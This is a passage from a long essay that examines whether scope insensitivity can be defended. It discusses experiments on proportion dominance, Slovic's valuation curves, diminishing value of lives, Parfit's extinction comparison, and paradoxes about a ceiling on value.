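Few of the students in the refugee experiments seem to have had such reasons in mind. When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked the first group to explain their preferences, one student mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, several of them as a reason to help the large camp. In the second experiment, a fear of riots or reinfection should have lowered the ratings most for large camps where almost nobody yet had clean water. But the ratings were lower by about the same amount for large camps that already had 93 per cent of the clean water they needed.

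Concern for the survival of a species could also justify attention to shares, since a population can become too small to recover. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, told 181 students that a hurricane had destroyed breeding platforms used by wood storks and that local groups wanted to rebuild 450 of them. Some read that the population was 1,100 storks and others that it was 25,000. The environmentalists among the students seem to have paid less attention to the share than the others did. They offered $18 for the small population and $19 for the large, while the other students offered $14 and $9. One would expect the opposite if concern for the species' survival explained why people attend to shares. However, only 57 students called themselves environmentalists, and the contrast between the groups was statistically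 reliable for offers to volunteer but not for money.

### Once the number is known

The share of a problem solved can help someone estimate how many lives a programme will save, but not if they already know the number. Someone who has counted the people in a theatre learns nothing more about how many there are from hearing that it is half full. Once the number of lives is known, the share is useful only as a possible clue to other effects, such as contagion.

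Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, gave 100 students scenarios that largely avoid such doubts. In one, a single fire engine can go to a small house, where it is certain to save exactly 10 of 10 people, or to a big house with 100 people. Half the students read that it would save exactly 10 people in the big house, and the other half read that it would save 11. Students chose the larger share 62 per cent of the time when both options saved the same number of people, and 35 per cent of the time when it meant saving one fewer. In a second study, online participants chose the larger share 52 per cent of the time when it meant a smaller total, though only one of the five scenarios was about human lives.

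People who gave up lives to save a larger share tended to answer faster. In the second study, they also scored lower on a test of numerical skill and on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. These correlations are modest, between 0.2 and 0.4. Neither speed nor puzzle scores were clearly linked to choosing the larger share when that choice saved no fewer lives. Quick answers can be right, but the pattern suggests that many of the people who gave up lives had not stopped to notice the loss and reject it.

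A defender can reply that people don't have to believe a number just because a questionnaire states it. If saving 230 of 920 people sounds harder to achieve than saving 225 of 300, it may be reasonable to trust the first figure less. A little distrust is enough to favour the second option, since it saves more people if the 230 is more than about 2 per cent too high. Other experiments would require much more distrust.

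| Experiment | Larger share | Larger number | Shortfall in the larger number that would make the options equal | Larger share preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartels | 225 of 300 | 230 of 920 | 2% | 48% |
| Mata, first study | 10 of 10 | 11 of 100 | 9% | 35% |
| Erlandsson, first study | 4 of 4 | 6 of 100 | 33% | 46% |
| Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues | 10,000 of 15,000 | 20,000 of 290,000 | 50% | 16% |

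(The percentages for Bartels and Mata cover all the scenarios in the study, not only the one shown.) If distrust explained these choices, support for the larger share should fall steadily as the necessary shortfall grows. It doesn't clearly do so, though the experiments differ too much in method for a strict test. Erlandsson's result is especially hard to explain by distrust, because participants read that the treatment worked equally well in both projects.

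People also tend to value the share less when someone spells out the trade-off. In another experiment, Bartels showed 70 students their earlier choices, with the differences in lives and in percentages written out, and asked how much weight each should have. Forty-nine gave more weight to the number of lives. Students who had leaned towards the larger share in a given case tended to say that they should have relied on it less, or on the number more. The share still received an average weight of 0.52, against 0.74 for the number. But most people rank it second on reflection, which makes it a weak basis for letting five more people die.

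### A share of what?

A share depends on a total, which the person describing the problem usually chooses. The two pedestrians in Pittsburgh are half the deaths at one intersection and about 0.1 per cent of those in Pennsylvania, and the footbridge saves them either way. In an example from Jenni and Loewenstein, a disease might kill everyone in the tenth of the population that is susceptible to it, or it might kill a tenth of a population that is all susceptible. The number of deaths is the same, and it would be odd to care more about the first case because the victims make up all of a smaller group.

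The anthrax case changes in the same way if one counts both cities together. Of the 1,220 people at risk, the first option saves 18.4 per cent and the second 18.9 per cent. When both shares are of the same total, the option that saves the larger share always saves more people. Share and number conflict here only because each city has its own total, and one could redraw those totals too. If the 230 people whom the antibiotic would save in the second city were the only people at risk in one district, the programme would save 100 per cent of those at risk there.

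Bartels also describes a real decision whose benefit looks small or large depending on the total it is compared with. In 1993 a waterborne parasite called Cryptosporidium made many people in Milwaukee ill. The next year the city allocated $89 million to improve its waterworks, partly to raise the proportion of the parasite they removed from about 99 per cent to 99.999 per cent. Bartels takes this as a sign of how much people value a complete solution, since the absolute improvement was small. It was only about 1 per cent of the parasites in the untreated water. But the parasites that got through, which are the ones that make people ill, would fall from one in 100 to one in 100,000, a reduction of 99.9 per cent. Whether the money was well spent depends on how many illnesses the change prevented, which neither percentage shows.

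Some group boundaries matter in themselves. Jenni and Loewenstein accept that one might reasonably be more upset by a disease that kills an entire family than by one that kills as many people scattered across the country. The last speakers of a language and the last members of a species are similar cases, because losing the whole group destroys something that would survive the loss of a part. But what is destroyed is a further good, which we can weigh alongside the lives. It gives no reason to prefer saving three-quarters of one city to saving more people in another.

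For a private donor who has ten minutes to compare two leaflets, a high share may be the best available sign that a charity is competent. A public agency can usually find out how many people each programme would save, and should then decide by that number. Advocates who lobby the agency will also learn to choose whichever total makes their share look high. Jenni and Loewenstein advise against using the size of the group in public policy, except perhaps when the group is defined by geography or a sensitive demographic characteristic.

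### Saving everyone with a small gift

A policy that prevented human extinction would save eight billion people out of eight billion. No programme can save a larger share of humanity, so someone who judges by shares should favour this policy over almost anything else. The boundary of the group is not arbitrary here either, since it leaves nobody out. Many defences of scope insensitivity make extinction seem less important than a count of lives would, but a preference for larger shares makes it seem more important.

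Real policies, however, only change the odds, and the share of the problem solved then again depends on how the policy is described. Suppose a policy reduces the chance that AI kills everyone from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This halves the risk, but it can also be described as raising humanity's chance of survival from 98 to 99 per cent, which sounds like very little. Under either description, the policy saves 80 million present lives in expectation (0.01 × 8 billion).

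The share of a problem solved can still matter to a government if a small remainder is enough to cause the disaster. If ten AI developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of building a system that kills everyone, the total risk is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. Making nine of them safe reduces it to 50 per cent, and making the tenth safe removes about as much risk as the first nine did together. If each developer poses only a 1 per cent risk, the total is 9.6 per cent, and making nine of them safe reduces it to 1 per cent. Whether a complete solution is worth much more than a nearly complete one therefore depends on how dangerous each developer is, not just on the share made safe.

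The same way of thinking gives the opposite verdict for a single donor. If the policy costs $1 billion, a $100 gift covers one ten-millionth of it, which looks negligible. Yet ten million such gifts would pay for the whole policy. Someone who judged everything by shares would vote for the policy as a citizen but refuse to contribute to it as a donor. The donor could also reverse the verdict by thinking of the same $100 as the entire cost of an hour or two of a researcher's time. Whether a small contribution is futile depends on what it changes, and the donor can't learn that from its share of a chosen total.

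## Does each further life saved matter less than the one before?

Someone who counts lives and ignores shares can still deny that every life adds the same value. A good has diminishing marginal value when each further unit adds less value than the last, as a tenth coat is worth less to its owner than a first. If saving lives were like this, saving 200,000 people might be only a little better than saving 2,000, and survey answers that barely change with the number of lives would be roughly right.

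### Four curves

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on the refugee-camp experiments, has spent decades studying the gap between how people value lives and how they ought to. His paper *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) plots four curves that relate the number of lives at stake to the value of saving them. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) gives their formulas, where N is the number of people at risk and X is the response to a single victim.

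| Curve | Response to N people at risk | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | X × N | A norm: all lives count equally |
| Accelerating | X × N up to a threshold T, then X × Nᵇ with b above 1 | A norm: the group must survive |
| Flattening | X × Nᵇ with b between 0 and 1 | A description of what people do |
| Collapsing | X × N⁻ᵇ with b between 0 and 1 | A description of what people sometimes do |

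The curve accelerates because very large losses threaten the community as well as its members. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) places the upward bend near the point where a few more deaths would wipe out a group or a species. Taken literally, the formula jumps at T. If T is 100 and b is 1.5, the response to 100 victims is 100X and the response to 101 is about 1,015X, so a smooth curve would express the idea better. Simulations in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, 2013) lend some support to the idea that large losses threaten the community. A disaster that kills many people at once can leave a population smaller over time than the same number of deaths spread over years, particularly if it kills children and young adults who would have had children of their own. But that result concerns the timing of deaths more than their number.

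Slovic calls the flattening curve psychophysical numbing because it resembles the way the senses work. In some studies of brightness, the exponent b is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. For a curve of this shape, b is the scope elasticity. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* compared a score for how strongly tweets reflected deaths with daily death counts in several countries, and found reliable exponents between 0.085 and 0.36. At these exponents, ten times as many deaths multiply the response by roughly 1.2 to 2.3.

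The collapsing curve describes cases in which people help less as the number of people in need grows. In Israel, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked for donations towards cancer treatment costing about $300,000. Some people saw a photograph of eight sick children who together needed that sum, and others saw one of the eight, who needed the same sum. People who saw one child gave far more. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues found that compassion could weaken with as few as two children.

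Hardly anyone defends this pattern when they see it. When Kogut and Ritov let people choose between giving to one of the eight children and giving to the other seven, 69 per cent chose the seven. Dickert and colleagues showed 41 people in Vienna the linear, flattening and collapsing curves as plans for distributing food aid in a village. About three-quarters chose the linear plan and nobody chose the collapsing one. But when the same people chose between saving 102 of 115 people from starvation and saving 105 of 247, about two-thirds of those who answered chose to save the 102. The sample is tiny, and the last question tests attention to proportions as much as to numbers, but the study gives no sign that people hold diminishing value as a principle. They seem to accept the linear benchmark but fail to apply it.

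### Remembered disasters

Olivola (2010), in *Death Tolls and our Perception of Human Fatalities*, points out that a rise from 10 deaths to 20 feels huge, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,010 feels trivial, although ten more people have died in each case. He suggests that the response flattens because people have no fixed internal scale for deaths. On his account, they compare a death toll with others they remember, and the higher it ranks among those, the more it shocks them.

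Suppose someone remembers ten deadly events, which killed 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 20, 60, 300 and 5,000 people. A new event that kills 10 people is at least as deadly as six of them, so it scores 60 per cent. An event with 20 deaths scores 70 per cent. Events with 1,000 and 1,010 deaths both score 90 per cent, because no remembered toll lies between them. The curve flattens because large disasters are rarer than small ones.

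Moat, Olivola and colleagues (2016) describe in *Searching Choices* how Olivola and Namika Sagara tested this. They collected records of natural and industrial disasters, counted news headlines containing phrases such as "10 people died", and asked people to recall deadly events and estimate the tolls. In all three sets of data, small tolls far outnumbered large ones. Changing the tolls that people considered also changed how they perceived a given loss. The flattening was stronger among people in Japan and the United States, where large disasters are rarer, than among people in India and Indonesia.

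Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) offer another explanation in *The Risks We Dread*. They found that people feared a risk that could kill 100 people more than one that could kill 10, but did not fear one that could kill 1,000 any more than one that could kill 100. They think this is because few people stay in active contact with more than about 100 others, and losing that whole circle could once have threatened a person's own survival.

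Neither account does much to defend scope insensitivity. If Olivola is right, a week of terrible news could make last month's earthquake seem less bad, though nothing about the earthquake has changed. Every disaster larger than the worst one a person remembers would also get the same rank, so one that killed 500 million people and one that killed everybody would both score 100 per cent.

### Is a good way of perceiving numbers also a way of valuing them?

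A defender might answer that the flattening is good design. The nervous system has limited precision, and as *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* notes, greater precision in one range means less elsewhere. It makes sense to put the most precision where it will be needed most. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a paper on how language models represent numbers, summarizes the standard result that when magnitudes occur with a frequency proportional to 1/s, where s is the size, a logarithmic code carries the most information. Equal ratios then feel like equal steps, so going from 10 to 100 feels like going from 100 to 1,000.

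This may well explain why people feel the way they do, and it means the feeling isn't a design flaw, but it doesn't establish what a life is worth. Seismologists also use a logarithmic scale, because earthquakes vary enormously in size and small ones are common. The ground shakes about a hundred times as far in a magnitude 8 earthquake as in a magnitude 6 one, and seismologists don't treat the larger as only a third worse because 8 is a third more than 6. A logarithmic code keeps the information about size, but people have to convert it back before using it.

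Strong feelings about deaths can also depend on a number that has little to do with how much people's help can achieve. Evangelidis and van den Bergh (2013), in *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, found that donations after natural disasters depend on how many people died, not on how many survivors were affected, although only survivors can benefit.

Perhaps the defender should say only that feelings ought to level off, which seems right. Slovic cites Robert Jay Lifton's work on the atomic bombings of Japan, where aid workers had to become unfeeling to do their jobs. A nurse whose grief doubled whenever the number of patients doubled would soon be unable to help any of them. But somebody still has to order the right number of beds. Slovic gives an alarming example of what happens when planners ignore the numbers, taken from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked among American nuclear planners.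 Between 1955 and 1961, the expected death toll of the US plan for war with the Soviet bloc rose from about 15 million to more than 200 million. According to Ellsberg, this happened because hydrogen bombs had replaced atomic bombs against the same targets, not because anybody had judged the extra deaths necessary.

### Why an extra person might add less

A better case for diminishing value starts from what lives contribute rather than from psychology. One such contribution is variety. If human life is valuable partly because people live in so many different ways, the first million people will add many new ways of living, while the million who bring the population to eight billion will mostly repeat what others already do.

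A toy model gives this idea a definite shape. Suppose there are four billion equally likely kinds of human life, and each person lives one of them at random. When n billion people are alive, the share of those kinds that somebody is living is very close to

V(n) = 1 − e^(−n/4)

where e is about 2.718. With one billion people the share is 22 per cent, with four billion it is 63 per cent, and with eight billion it is 86 per cent. (V can never pass 1, and a ceiling of that sort has consequences of its own for risky choices.)

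Each further person may also add less to culture and knowledge. The more people there are, the more likely it is that somebody else would have made a given discovery or written a similar song. Newton and Leibniz, for example, each invented calculus, so mathematics would have had it even if one of them had never lived. But in a bigger population, more people can enjoy each song, and a discovery that saves one life in a thousand saves more lives. So the total value of contributions may not level off as the population grows, even if the number of new ones does.

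Some theories of population ethics, the study of how the number of people affects the value of an outcome, reach a similar conclusion in another way. On the total view, adding a happy person always increases the value of an outcome by that person's full welfare. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, on this view, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this conclusion repugnant. One way to avoid it is to count added people for less as the population grows. Thomas Hurka defended a view of this kind in *Value and Population Size* (1983), on which an extra person matters a great deal when humanity is small and much less when it is large.

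These arguments are reasonable, but they don't justify valuing 2,000 lives about as much as 200,000. Even 200,000 people are a tiny fraction of eight billion, and V(n) is almost a straight line over so small a range. Losing 200,000 people from the present population lowers V by about 100.002 times as much as losing 2,000. The curve could justify valuing the two about equally only if it restarted with each disaster, so that the first deaths in every earthquake mattered a great deal and later ones hardly at all. The arguments from variety, culture and population ethics give no reason why it would.

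### Counting up from nobody or down from everybody

Whether each further life saved matters less depends on what is supposed to diminish. If each additional person alive adds less value than the one before, successive deaths become worse as the population shrinks. Let V(n) be the value of having n billion people alive, and suppose that people die a billion at a time. The first billion deaths reduce the population from eight billion to seven, a loss of V(8) − V(7) = 0.865 − 0.826, or about 0.04. The last billion reduce it from one billion to zero, a loss of V(1) − V(0), or about 0.22. The last billion deaths are nearly six times as bad as the first.

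Suppose instead that the badness of a disaster is the square root of the number of deaths, in billions. The first billion deaths then add 1 to the badness, while the eighth and last billion add √8 − √7, or about 0.18.

| What diminishes | Cost of the first billion deaths | Cost of the last billion deaths | Eight billion deaths compared with one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (linear benchmark) | 1 | 1 | 8 times as bad |
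| Value of people alive, 1 − e^(−n/4) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 22 times as bad |
| Badness of deaths, square root | 1 | 0.18 | 2.8 times as bad |

(The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

Both rules use a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. But V(n) applies it to the number of people alive, starting from an empty world, while the square root applies it to the number of deaths, starting from the present population. If each additional person adds less value than the one before, each additional death is a greater loss than the one before, because it removes someone from a smaller population. The badness of deaths then follows a version of Slovic's accelerating curve, which makes extinction worse than a count of deaths would suggest. Extinction is less bad than that count suggests only if each additional death matters less than the one before.

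Students in the refugee experiments preferred saving lives in a smaller camp, which fits a rule that measures harm by the square root of the number of deaths. If everyone in each camp would otherwise die, saving 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000 reduces the square root of the deaths from 104.9 to 80.6, a gain of 24. Saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000 reduces it from 500 to 495.5, a gain of less than 5. The rule describes what the students did, but it is very hard to accept as a principle.

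Under the square-root rule, the total badness depends on what counts as a single disaster. Eight disasters that each kill a billion people have a total badness of 8 if they are scored separately, but only 2.8 if they are scored as one catastrophe with eight stages, although the same people die. The rule can also rank two smaller disasters as worse than a single one that kills more people. With deaths counted in millions, two epidemics that kill 900,000 people each score 1.90 (2 × √0.9), while one that kills 1.9 million scores only 1.38 (√1.9), although it kills 100,000 more people.

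A defender could say that each further death adds less to the tragedy of an event, even though it makes the world worse by just as much. The square root may then fairly describe how a historian feels when turning from one massacre to the next. But a health ministry that used it to allocate vaccines would let people die because others had died first.

### A life in a crowded world

The main objection to diminishing value applies to both rules. If someone pulls a stranger out of a river and later hears that lifeboats saved a thousand people on the other side of the world that day, it would be bizarre to conclude that the rescue was less worthwhile. The stranger would have lost just as much by dying, however many other people survived.

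The thousand people aren't a problem for V(n), because they hardly change the total, but larger numbers are. If astronomers found another eight billion people on a distant planet and V(n) covered everyone, each life on Earth would contribute 86 per cent less value than it did the day before, and the death of everyone on Earth would be 86 per cent less bad. Philosophers raise the same difficulty about the past. If everyone who has ever lived counts towards the total, the value of saving a child today depends on how many people lived in ancient Egypt. Counting only the people the rescuer can affect would create a similar problem, because a life would then lose value whenever a new technology, such as a longer-range rocket, brought more people within reach.

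The best reply, I think, would be to stop treating V(n) as a measure of what each person is worth. Variety and culture are goods that people produce together, and each person's stake in staying alive is a separate matter. One can count both. If d is the number of deaths in billions and k is the weight one gives to the shared goods, then

badness = d + k × (V(8) − V(8 − d))

The first term counts every death in full. The second adds 0.04k for the first billion deaths and 0.22k for the last billion. On this combined view, a person's worth doesn't depend on strangers. The fate of the shared goods still does, but that seems much less strange, since one speaker's death endangers a language less when it has a million other speakers. However, the view is no longer a defence of scope insensitivity, because for any positive k, large disasters are worse than a count of deaths implies.

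### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is best and the death of everyone is worst. Parfit expected most people to say that the difference between the first two outcomes is greater than the difference between the last two, but he thought the difference between the last two was much greater. Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk* that Parfit expected most people to focus on the individuals who die, whereas he cared most about the future that extinction would destroy.

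None of the rules in the table supports Parfit when applied only to people now alive. A war that killed 99 per cent would leave about 80 million survivors. On the linear benchmark, the step from peace to that war is 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction. With V(n) it is still 43 times as large, and with the square root about 200 times. Diminishing value of people alive gives the last deaths more weight, but not nearly enough to make the second step larger than the first.

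Counting the people who would have lived later can reverse the comparison. Suppose the survivors of the 99 per cent war would recover, so that F billion future people would live after either that war or peace, and each of them counts as much as a person alive today. Then 7.92 billion lives are lost in the first step and 0.08 + F billion in the second. The second loss is larger if F exceeds 7.84, which is about how many billion people are born in sixty years at the present rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity has the potential for at least 10¹⁶ future lives. But Parfit's arithmetic requires that failing to bring a happy person into existence be a loss comparable to a death, which many people don't accept.

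Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They changed "peace" to "no catastrophe" and reduced the 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which step was greater. In the British control group, 83 per cent ranked them this way. A second group answered the same questions about zebras, and a third about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them. A fourth read a reminder to consider long-term consequences, and a fifth read that any survivors would go on to an extremely long and happy future.

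| Version | British public: last step greater | US public: last step greater |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US sample, which narrowly missed significance. Among Oxford students, 37 per cent called the last step greater in the control version, compared with 77 per cent in the version with the happy future. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Of the 28 who reached the question, 24 called the last step greater even without a prompt.

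So Parfit was right about most people, at least in these samples. But the control answers don't support diminishing badness. With 80 per cent dead, the first step involves four times as many deaths as the second, so someone who counted every present death equally would call the first step greater, as would someone who applied V(n). The answers show that most people are thinking about those who die in the catastrophe, but not how much weight they give to each death.

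The reminder matters more for a defender of ordinary judgment. Participants read only that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, which they presumably knew, yet this doubled the proportion who found the last step greater. Some may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Still, people who had considered future generations and decided to give them little weight should not have changed their answers so readily. The happy-future version is harder to interpret because it also supplies new facts. Someone can coherently deny that an ordinary future is worth more than the lives of billions while accepting that a paradise would be.

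Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About two-thirds of the American participants and 70 per cent of the Chinese called extinction within the next hundred years bad. When Americans ranked eight public issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare and poverty but above transport and car crashes. The median American participant put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority.

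In one of their experiments, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. On the linear benchmark, a disaster that kills 8,000 times as many people deserves the same priority at one eight-thousandth of the probability. Even if someone would prioritise the city only when its destruction was certain, their threshold for extinction should therefore be 0.0125 per cent, far below 9.5 per cent. The city question also did not change how participants divided resources between extinction and other issues such as schools and hospitals. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may simply care more about relieving suffering that exists now. If so, their ranking depends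 on whom they think society should help first, which is consistent with agreeing that the eight-billionth death is as bad as the first.

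## Does a ceiling on value make enormous stakes matter less?

Each additional life saved can add less value than the one before without the total reaching a limit. If saving N people is worth √N, then rescuing one person for certain is worth 1, while a one in a thousand chance of saving two million is worth √2,000,000 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.4. Someone who follows this rule and maximises expected value should let the one person die and take the chance of saving two million. The same is true for any smaller chance, provided the number of people who might be saved is large enough.

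Some theorists avoid this result by holding that value approaches a limit that no quantity of good can exceed, just as the share of possible ways of life being lived can never pass 100 per cent. If a rescue that is sure to succeed is worth half the limit, no gamble with less than an even chance of success can be better, however many lives it might save.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, because it multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than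 one chance in 10²¹ of working and, as expected, dies that night.

A reckless theory implies that every trade in the chain is an improvement. So for any sure good, however great, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize would make the gamble better. A timid theory implies that one of the trades is not an improvement, because at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options hard to accept, and concentrate on recklessness and timidity.

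For anyone who maximises expected value, timidity amounts to believing in a ceiling on value. Suppose that t extra years of life have the value t/(t + 100), so the ceiling is 1 and 100 years are worth half of it. The dying person should then accept five trades and stop with a ticket for 100,000 years, which are worth 0.999001. The next ticket is 0.1 per cent less likely to work, so its prize must be worth more than 0.999001 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.000001. Nothing can be worth more than 1, so the person should turn the ticket down whether it offers a million years, 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years or eternity.

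Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra years of happy life has a ceiling, though one may seem sensible because it is hard to imagine what anyone would do with more than 100,000 years. They find a ceiling even less plausible for other goods, such as saving lives.

### What a ceiling costs

Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a rescue that saves 1,000 people. An engineer can redesign the rescue to save 10,000, but the new design will fail one time in a hundred and then save only 999. That is clearly an improvement. Each further redesign multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller number by one. After a thousand redesigns, the rescue has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If each step is an improvement, the last design is better than the first. But if saving 1,000 people is worth 99 per cent of the ceiling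 on value, the last design cannot be better. Beckstead and Thomas show that a case like this exists wherever one puts the ceiling.

A ceiling can also make people absurdly cautious. Another of their examples offers a choice between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years are close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

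A ceiling on the total value of good lives, like other kinds of diminishing value, makes the value of each life depend on the lives of distant strangers. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can overturn an easy choice. One option has a tiny chance of creating some happy lives here. The other has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many, but succeeds only if a remote galaxy is full of happy people. If those people would bring the total close enough to the ceiling, the second option is no better than the first, even though nothing anyone does here affects them.

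Even with a ceiling on value, it can be better to bet on a very unlikely possibility. Imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was also wonderful, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. If the total value of history has a ceiling, a wonderful past leaves almost no room for improvement, while a terrible past leaves more. An act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real could then be better than one that helps everyone alive if it isn't, even though there is almost certainly no conspiracy.

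### What it costs to have none

Recklessness has its own absurd results. The best known comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a one in two chance of 2 units of value, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. On a reckless view, the gamble is therefore better than any prize it could give. Whatever someone wins, they should want to swap it for another ticket, even though they know they will want to swap the next prize too.

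A reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. It could build a utopia, but it spends nearly all its resources on research into infinite value and continues as long as any doubt remains.

Someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling may still end up reckless. If they treat moral uncertainty like a bet and give weight to every theory they take seriously, then under fairly weak assumptions their utility function is a weighted sum of those theories' utility functions. Adding one unbounded function to several bounded ones makes the sum unbounded, so even slight confidence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. One could take this as a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

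In a blog post replying to the paradox, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that people may simply put decision theory aside when it gives bad results, since humans managed without it for almost all of their history. That would allow the dying person to keep a good ticket without having a theory of when to stop. It is less useful to a government, which has to decide how much to spend on a small risk of an enormous loss and should be able to explain the decision. (One can also avoid recklessness by ignoring tiny probabilities, but that is a rule about chances and doesn't limit how much anything is worth.)

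Believing in a ceiling on value isn't a simple mistake, since every option has serious drawbacks. But the argument for a ceiling is based on prizes like 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life. It gives no reason to put the ceiling so low that saving 200,000 lives is hardly better than saving 2,000. With a ceiling that low, saving eight billion lives would also be hardly better than saving 2,000.

### A ceiling on what?

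*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is about how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future. The essay comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. One guarantees a happy, free and peaceful civilisation of a hundred billion people in our solar system. The other has a 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly ideal future across the reachable universe, and otherwise leads to extinction. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the number people settle, the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times better than the guarantee. This is one of the results that make a ceiling on value attractive.

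The ceiling could apply to the value of the whole universe. According to leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and it may well contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then be a tiny part of the total. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, as with the loss of 200,000 people out of eight billion, so doing twice as much good is worth almost exactly twice as much.

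If the rest of the universe is already close to the ceiling, everything humans do is worth less, but by almost exactly the same factor. The comparison between the guarantee and the gamble hardly changes, and neither does the comparison between preventing extinction and building hospitals. A ceiling on the universe may protect a theory from the devil's larger numbers, but it makes almost no difference to human decisions. (If humanity is alone in a small universe, this argument fails.)

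The ceiling affects those decisions only if it is fairly low and applies to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a ceiling violates stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a fair coin toss. This version of their example shows how good the world will be after each choice, in arbitrary units.

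| Choice | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Option A gives an even chance of a world at 10 or 20, and option B gives an even chance of a world at 10 or 21. B therefore dominates A, and anyone who wants the world to be good should choose it. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 21. Suppose that a difference of d is worth d/(d + 10), which has a ceiling of 1. A is then worth 0.5 and B only about 0.34. B would still be worth less than A if the 21 were a billion, because half of a value below 1 is below 0.5.

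Greaves and colleagues focus mainly on individual donors. They imagine Evie, who has $1,000 to give and believes that money for preventing extinction does the most good in expectation. But her own gift has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction, so she prefers a health charity that will probably do some modest good. Risk aversion can justify this preference only if she is averse to the risk that her own gift will achieve nothing. If she were averse to risks to the world as a whole, she might well have more reason to help prevent a catastrophe.

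Wanting one's own gift to succeed can also make everyone's gifts do less good in total. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe programme and a risky one. The safe programme saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing a tenth of a life. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Donors who care enough about the risk to their own gift will both choose the safe programme and do 3.8 lives' worth of good between them. If both had chosen the risky one, they would have saved four lives for certain. A ministry in charge of both budgets would have no reason to choose the safe programme. Greaves and colleagues say that wanting to make a difference oneself isn't the same as wanting the world to go well, but they don't say that it is wrong.

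Anyone who accepts a ceiling on good must also decide whether there is a limit to how bad things can get. A limit seems implausible, because it implies that adding much more suffering to a world already full of it could make that world hardly any worse. But without one, the theory can end up favouring extinction. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the happy solar system a value of 0.8, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −10,000. On those figures, extinction is better than survival if survival carries more than about a 0.008 per cent chance of the worst future, even if it otherwise guarantees the happy one.

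### How much risk is infinite wealth worth?

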